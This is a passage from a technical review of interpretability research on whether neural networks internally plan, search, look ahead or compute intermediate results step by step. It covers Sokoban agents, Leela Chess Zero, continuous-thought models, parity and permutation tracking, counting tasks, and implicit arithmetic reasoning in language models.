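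Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. The groups differ in size, so the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which caused a 41.3% drop. Editing the box channels changed the move as intended in 86.3% of cases and editing the player channels in 53.2%, counting any alternative direction. Edits using the probes had succeeded in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases, respectively. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

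The researchers could then study how the network builds the plan, by examining the weights that connect one path channel to another. These weights form kernels, small grids of numbers that the network applies in the same way at every square:

1. Kernels that read the board start short pieces of path at the boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each piece by a square at a time. If the channel for "right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel at the square to the left. Weaker kernels add turns.
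3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so that another route can form.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

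This settles part of the disagreement by showing that the network holds alternative routes at the same time, at least briefly, and has a mechanism for choosing between them. The squares on the partial paths are the candidates reached so far, and the ends of those paths are the frontier. The same kernels work at every square. When the researchers strengthened them by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level although it had trained on 10-by-10 grids (including the outer walls), which a table of remembered routes would not do.

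Whether the process counts as a search under the 2024 definition depends on what counts as evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the channel values to estimates of how good each move is, but the values don't measure the length of a route. The network tends to choose the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner. It therefore selects a good plan without calculating and comparing a total value for each plan. This is still a procedure, and the researchers found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they had trained independently.

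### Future moves in chess

The Sokoban network can use extra ticks to extend its plan, but a chess network that chooses its move in one pass has to do any looking ahead within a fixed number of layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines such a network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The researchers switched off the search that the full program runs outside the network. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Unlike the networks trained on lists of moves, it receives the current board as input, so decoding the board from it would reveal little about what it computes.

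The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should have information about the rook move before it chooses the knight move.

For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activation at one square with the activation at that square from the changed board. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the next most influential square lowered the log odds by only 0.55,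 enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The researchers set that connection to zero and left the head's other 4,095 connections intact. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the other connections together had a much smaller effect.

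Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. In the example, the heads that follow rook moves could show what a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from reading the third move's square in puzzles that continue beyond that move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

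They also trained a probe that finds the third move's square by comparing each square's activation with the activation at the first move's square. It was right 92% of the time on Leela and 15% on a copy with random weights. This difference might only mean that training made common tactical patterns easier to decode. The patching results are stronger evidence of looking ahead because they show that a square with no direct role in the first move strongly affects that move, and that the information travels along the path that looking ahead would require.

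However, the patch replaced everything at h4, not just a variable for the third move, so it doesn't show whether the activation there represents "the rook will move here" or something less specific, such as "a rook here would give checkmate". The puzzles are also unrepresentative because the researchers selected ones that require looking ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

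Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela represents the correct line, not whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

Looking ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead fails or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "learned priors override look-ahead". A future move decoded from Leela may therefore be one the network worked out but did not act on.

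### Frontiers in continuous thoughts

Language models usually reason in several steps by writing words and reading them back. In a method called Coconut, the model instead feeds its final activation vector, called a continuous thought, back to itself as the next input. Unlike a written word, this vector can be a mixture of several possibilities.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how a two-layer transformer could use such vectors for breadth-first search. The network receives a list of edges, a starting node and two candidate destinations, and has to say which destination it can reach. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

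t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summing over all nodes v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the size of that set, and u_v is the vector for node v. In the five-node graph, the first thought is (u_S + u_A + u_B)/√3.

To produce the next thought, the first layer copies the two ends of each edge to one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at a node it contains, which adds the node at the other end. If the thought contains S, A and B, this step adds C and D. The MLP then removes noise and gives the nodes equal weight. At the end, the network selects whichever candidate destination is in the mixture.

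Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on problems that needed three or four steps. It answered almost all of them correctly, while networks of the same size that wrote out their steps or answered directly got about 75% right. To test whether the network had learned the construction, they took the dot product of each thought with each node's vector. Reached nodes scored higher than unreached ones, and frontier nodes scored higher than other reached nodes. This measurement doesn't use a trained probe, so the result can't be explained by a probe learning to compute the frontier.

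The table shows the average attention an edge received when the network produced each thought, summed over all heads.

| Where the edge starts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached node | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Frontier node, edge on the best route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

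The construction would treat every reached node equally. The trained network instead favours the frontier and, increasingly, the best route. So by the fourth step, it resembles a network that follows one path while giving some weight to alternatives.

The training method could account for much of this pattern. At each stage of training, the network learns to predict the next node on a correct route after a certain number of thoughts. If it can't yet identify which frontier node is on the route, its best prediction spreads the probability over several of them. The vector that produces this prediction becomes the next thought at later stages. A mixture of frontier nodes may therefore reflect an uncertain prediction, whether or not the network later uses it to search.

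### Why training keeps several branches

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analyse a simplified version of this training. Before softmax, the network's score for node v as the next node is

score(v) = (r_v + μ d_v) / √K,

where r_v is 1 if the current thought already contains v and 0 otherwise, d_v is the number of edges leading to v from nodes in the thought, and K is the number of nodes in the thought. The learned quantity μ measures how strongly the network follows edges.

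Suppose the thought contains S, A and B, and the correct next node is D. Without the common factor 1/√3, the scores are 1 for S, 1 + μ for A and B, 2μ for C, and μ for D. Raising μ from zero brings D's score closer to S's. But C has two incoming edges, so its score rises twice as fast as D's, and beyond some point a larger μ makes D less likely. If we apply the paper's formula to this step alone, training stops at μ = 0.5. The scores are then 1 for S, 1.5 for A and B, 1 for C and 0.5 for D, so the new thought contains every node.

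If μ grew without limit, C would crowd out D, and the network would lose the correct branch. The proof requires some other node to have more incoming edges than the correct one, as C does here. In a trained two-layer network, the researchers used the difference in raw attention scores between frontier edges and other edges as a stand-in for μ. This difference levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the data. When they trained a network to accept any reachable node as correct, the difference kept growing, as the theory predicts.

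The simplified network doesn't favour the frontier, since A and B score higher than C and D. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in practice, training discourages the network from returning to nodes it has already explored. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) also studies how training can produce these mixtures. It points out that they differ mathematically from the better-known "superposition", in which a network stores many features in overlapping directions.

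### Removing the thoughts

None of this shows that the network needs the frontier in its thoughts. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether it does, using the 12-layer GPT-2 small after Coconut training on similar graph problems. They also trained a control that replaced the thoughts with learned vectors that were the same for every problem. The control went through the same training stages but fed nothing back to itself.

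After each thought, the researchers measured the probability that the model would name the nodes at the corresponding depth. In the Coconut model, which feeds its thoughts back, the probability of the correct nodes rose from one thought to the next. Earlier research had taken this rise as a sign of breadth-first search. The control showed the same pattern without this feedback. A third model fed its thoughts back, but its training stages were partly mixed up, and it showed the reverse pattern. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the order of training than on the feedback.

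The researchers then removed the thoughts and made the models answer directly. They did the same with models trained on arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Graphs, with thoughts (%) | Graphs, without (%) | Arithmetic, with thoughts (%) | Arithmetic, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

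Since a model might use another method when its thoughts are missing, Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on a different problem and restored some of its activations from the original run. On graphs, restoring the activations at the problem's own tokens largely recovered the original answer, but restoring the thoughts did not recover it at all. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together worked best for Coconut. The method can therefore detect thoughts that matter, which makes the graph result much more convincing evidence that this model did not use the frontier, even though it could be decoded.

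The 12-layer model may have searched the graph while reading the problem, which transformers can do in more than one way. Jenner and colleagues cite Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), who identified the algorithm a small transformer uses to find paths in trees. The algorithm, backward chaining, starts at the goal and moves from each node to its parent until it reaches the start. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so the path never branches and the network needs no frontier. In the five-node graph, working back from D gives B and then S, without visiting A or C. Failure to decode A and C would therefore not show that a network had merely remembered the route.

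Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe another method, in which a transformer merges sets of reachable nodes. If each node stores the set of nodes within one step of it, merging the sets stored at those nodes gives every node within two steps, and a second merge gives every node within four. Two merges would be enough for the graph problems here, and a probe for a frontier that advances one step per layer would not detect them.

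A two-layer network has much less room for this, so Zhu and colleagues' network may well need its thoughts. Networks of the same size that answered directly got only about 75% right, but they were trained separately, rather than being the same network with its thoughts removed. A direct test would be to edit a single node in a thought. In the five-node graph, removing B from the first thought should keep D out of the second, but C should still appear because A also leads to it. Removing A instead should leave both C and D in the second thought. If the network answers after two thoughts, only removing B should stop it from finding D.

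## Whether the variables appear one step at a time

A network can compute and use every variable in a procedure without computing them in the procedure's order. A model that feeds its continuous thoughts back to itself has to compute those thoughts one after another. But a transformer that answers in a single pass processes all its input symbols at once, so it doesn't have to finish with one symbol before starting on the next.

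What counts as a step depends on the network. In a recurrent network, such as the ones trained on nested arithmetic, a step is one update of the hidden state. A step in a transformer may be one layer, and when a language model writes out its reasoning, each token is also a step.

### Three ways to find the parity of 1011

A string's parity is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A serial method reads 1011 from left to right and flips its result at every 1, so its results after each digit are 1, 1, 0 and 1. A pairwise method first finds the parities of 10 and 11, which are 1 and 0, and then combines them to get 1. A third method counts the 1s, gets 3, and checks whether 3 is odd.

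All three are procedures that give the right answer for every string. But for a string of 1,000 digits, the serial method needs 1,000 updates, while the pairwise method needs only ten rounds because each round doubles the length of the pieces.

The best probe target for separating the first two methods is the parity of the last two digits. The pairwise method computes it before the answer, and the serial method never computes it. The parity of the first three digits also separates them, because only the serial method computes it. The parity of the first two digits does not help, because both methods compute it. Both useful targets are 0 for 1011, so the researcher also needs strings where they differ, such as 1000, where the first three digits have parity 1 and the last two have parity 0.

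A linear probe that reads the digits separately can get at most 75% of cases right for either target, for the same reason that it can't compute (a + b) mod 10. The number of 1s is a much worse target, because it is a weighted sum of the digits.

If the network has to output the parity after every digit, its last layer must represent 1, 1, 0 and 1 whatever method it uses. Only the layer at which each value first appears can then be evidence about the method.

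### Shortcuts through a sequence

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out how few layers a transformer needs for tasks of this kind. An automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols:

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t),

where q_t is the state after symbol t, σ_t is the symbol, and δ is the rule for changing state. For parity, the state is 0 or 1, and the symbol 1 switches it. The equation looks inherently serial, but Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can always compute the states with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

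The proof combines the effects of symbols instead of the states. In the parity task, 10 switches the state and 11 leaves it unchanged. One can work out the combined effect of the third and fourth symbols without knowing the automaton's state when it reaches them. A network that works like this holds rules for getting from one state to another, so a probe trained only to find states could miss most of its intermediate variables.

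Some tasks need even fewer layers. For parity, one layer is enough, because attention can add up the 1s at all positions at once and the MLP can then check whether the total is odd. Tracking the order of three objects takes a little more. Each rearrangement of three objects matches a rotation of a triangle, possibly combined with a flip. If action t rotates the triangle by k_t thirds of a turn, the total rotation is

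K = Σ s_t k_t mod 3,

where s_t is 1 if the number of flips before action t is even and −1 if it is odd. A network can find the parity of the flips at every position first, then add up the rotations with the right signs.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar construction. Its proof builds a complicated task from simpler components. Some layers represent the partial results for the first components, an MLP turns these into inputs for the next component, and further layers process those inputs. The variables appear in order from layer to layer, but each stage covers the whole sequence. Finding variables in order across layers is therefore not evidence that the network goes through the input one symbol at a time.

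Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. Each network was trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny share of those possible, so a lookup table can't explain the results. The networks had at most 16 layers for 100 symbols, so they can't have processed the sequences one symbol per layer.

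The researchers do not claim that the trained networks follow the constructions in their proofs, but the mistakes on parity suggest that those networks count the 1s. Accuracy fell when the share of 1s differed from the 50% used in training, and it was lower on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. A network that counts must learn separately whether each total is odd, so it should fail on unfamiliar totals. A serial method holds only a 0 or a 1 at each step, so it never encounters an unfamiliar total. Recurrent networks made no mistakes on the same strings, and neither did transformers that learned to write out the states one at a time.

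### Two methods for tracking permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside transformer language models to see which kind of method they had learned. They trained the models to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

Before they examined the models, the researchers worked out what probes should find under each method. A serial method that applies one rearrangement per layer extends the solved part of the sequence by one position each time. A pairwise method doubles it:

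| Layers completed | Positions solved, serial | Positions solved, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | all 100 |

The researchers tested the same prediction by patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final order, and then restored the original activations at one layer for the first few positions. If this brings back the original answer, information about the first rearrangement must still have been in those positions; otherwise, it had already moved to later ones. The number of positions they have to restore to bring back the answer should grow by one per layer under the serial method and double under the pairwise method, as in the table.

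All the models that Li and colleagues describe in detail showed the doubling pattern in both tests, but they fell into two groups. In the first group, the pairwise method accounted for the whole result. Models in the second group found early on whether the permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce (its parity), and used something like the pairwise method for the rest.

Probe results and attention patterns both separate the two groups. Three objects can be in six possible orders, three of each parity, so if a network represented only the parity, a probe should give the correct order a probability of one third. In the second group, the probability was about one third by around the second layer. Some early attention heads in these models also concentrated on the rearrangements with odd parity. The strongest head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3%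 for the strongest in the first group.

Patching gave more direct evidence. In the middle layers of the second group, restoring the early positions moved the model towards the original answer but left it with the wrong parity. The parity from the changed sequence had apparently already reached the last position, while the rest of the information had not. Jiang's erasures showed that networks depend on decoded parities and permutations, and these patches add evidence about when two parts of one answer reach the last position.

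Li and colleagues found no sign of the serial method, but a 12-layer network could hardly have used it, since at one rearrangement per layer it would solve only 13 of the 100 positions. Sequences of ten rearrangements would be a fairer test because the network would have enough layers for either method. The lack of a method with a fixed number of layers is more informative for three objects, because the formula for the triangle shows that one exists.

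The researchers describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient for each method. Restoring a whole set of positions shows how far the information has travelled, but not whether it takes the form of a combined rearrangement.

The result for one network also does not carry over to another of the same design. The order of the training examples alone could change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the pure pairwise method and the parity method, while Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise method if they had already trained on text and the parity method if they had not. The two groups also failed differently on sequences longer than those in training. Models that had learned the parity method still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right.

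### Keeping a count or starting again

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compares recurrent networks with transformers on a counting task. The network reads between 1 and 20 symbols, then a signal, and must produce the same number of response symbols before it stops. The researchers withheld four of the quantities from training and analysed networks that were more than 99% accurate.

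A network can do the task by counting up while reading and down while responding, and stopping at 0. It can also look back over the whole sequence at each position, adding 1 for every symbol read and subtracting 1 for every response. After three symbols and two responses, both methods give 1, so the network should respond once more. Only the first method requires keeping the count from one position to the next.

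In recurrent networks trained with different symbols for reading and responding, swapping a learned part of the hidden state changed the number of responses as the first method predicts. A method with separate counts of symbols and responses matched the results less well.

In two-layer transformers, the researchers replaced the whole activation at one position after the first layer with one from another sequence. If the network carried a running count in that activation, it should have continued from the other sequence's count. In 96.4% of cases, it behaved as if nothing had changed. It did the same in 94.9% of cases in a version of the task with extra symbols that the network had to ignore, so that position no longer revealed the count. These transformers evidently recompute the answer from earlier symbols at every position.

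Grant and colleagues also proved a general version of a point Nanda and colleagues had made about Othello-GPT, that a transformer needs another layer for each update of a running state. The proof assumes that the network can compute each state only from the one before it. The pairwise method avoids this limit by combining stretches of the sequence before the state at the start of each stretch has been computed. So a transformer can represent the correct running state at every position, as Li and colleagues' models do, even if it has too few layers to compute that state one update at a time.

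Swaps don't always show which method a network uses, even when the network is recurrent. When reading and responding used the same symbol, rotations gave poor results. A more flexible linear map was over 95% accurate for the single count, but it did equally well for the two separate counts. The single count is the difference between the other two, so a linear map can convert one description into the other.

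### Problems answered without written steps

*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines implicit reasoning as multi-step inference that a model performs without writing out any of the steps. Such reasoning is harder to study than parity because a word problem can often be solved in several ways.

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, probed language models for the intermediate results of multi-step problems. When Yu told the models to answer without writing steps, but did not train them to do so, the probes found hardly any trace of these results. Models trained to reason without written steps did compute them. Changing the format of the problem affected performance in both cases. Yu suggests that models without this training may rely on experience instead of strict reasoning.

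Training also matters for combining facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites earlier findings that models need training on questions that combine facts, as well as knowledge of each fact. Models also struggled when the two facts came from different paragraphs of the training text.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) studies chains of arithmetic in which each line can use the result of an earlier one. It concludes that models can learn to work through the steps internally if the lines in their training data always follow the order of the calculation. Models trained on lines in varying order tend to rely on shortcuts instead.

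The shortcuts fail when a variable comes after a minus sign. Suppose x = 8 − 3 and y = x + 4. Adding all the numbers with their signs gives the correct answer, 8 − 3 + 4 = 9, so a network can find y without computing x. But if y = 9 − x, the same shortcut gives 8 − 3 + 9 = 14, and the right answer is 4. The paper finds that leading language models have this difficulty too. Problems that use only addition are therefore a poor test of step-by-step reasoning, because a transformer can add all the numbers at once, as it can count the 1s in a string.

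A model can also work out what a solution requires before it calculates anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examines small models that write out their solutions to grade-school problems. Probes could identify which quantities a solution would need before the model had written the first step. This is evidence of a plan, but the model still did the calculation in the written steps.

### Nine, then seven

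*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives the clearest recent example of unspoken results appearing in order. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", they read the model's activations layer by layer. The first relevant words to appear were "arithmetic" and "math", followed by "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The last layers showed the next piece of the word the model was copying.

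The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates for each layer how a small change in the activation affects the model's final activations at that position and later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand ordinary texts. Multiplying an activation by this average and applying the model's output step gives a score for every word. Nobody trains the lens on arithmetic, so it can't have learned to square 3 by itself.

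The sequence of "nine" and then "seven" is only one example. When the researchers repeated the mental arithmetic over many trials, they counted a success if the target ranked first at any layer and position, which measures whether it appears but not when. The order in the example could also arise if the model works out 9 and 7 by separate routes and 7 takes more layers to become readable.

The paper also describes swapping one word's direction for another's. After the model had silently chosen a sport, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made it name rugby. In a larger test with 14 kinds of item, the swapped-in item was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. These swaps show that the model uses the directions to report what it has chosen. According to the paper, suppressing all such directions leaves the model fluent but makes complex internal reasoning difficult. This is evidence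 that the reasoning depends on the directions, but not that it uses them in a particular order.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, moving activations from written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama's written reasoning and 28% of those from Qwen's led to the correct answer. A linear probe separated these from the rest fairly well, with average scores of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

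For each question, the researchers then built a direction from the activations that had worked and those that had not. Rotating the prompt's last activation to align with this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Both models did better than they had with full written reasoning (69% and 77%).

However, the researchers needed to know the correct answer to choose the successful activations, and each direction worked only for its own question. Averaging the directions over a task removed the gain. On a yes-or-no question, a direction might do little more than push the model towards "yes". On the arithmetic tasks, the models still wrote out short calculations, with Llama using about 39 tokens per grade-school problem instead of 179, so the results don't show that the models can do the whole calculation internally. The researchers also did not decode the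 intermediate results or the order in which they formed.

### Timing and early swaps

If a network computes step by step, each variable should become decodable after the variables it depends on. But the same order could appear because some variables are harder to decode than others, so researchers also need to change an early variable and check the effect on the later ones and the answer.

Suppose a researcher changes the parity of the first two digits of 1011 from 1 to 0. Under the serial method, the parity of the first three digits should then change from 0 to 1, and the answer from 1 to 0. Under the pairwise method, the answer should also change to 0, but the parity of the last two digits should stay the same. Because the answer should change the same way under both methods, it can't distinguish them on its own. The researcher could instead change the parity of the first three digits,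 which should affect the answer only if the network works serially.

Researchers have to change the early variable after it has formed and before the later one has. If they change it too early, the network may overwrite the change, and if they change it too late, the later variable will already have its value. For 3² − 2, they would replace "nine" with "eight" in the layers where "nine" appears, then decode the later layers. "Seven" should become "six" if the model subtracts 2 from the result it has just found, but should still appear if the model reaches 7 without using that result.
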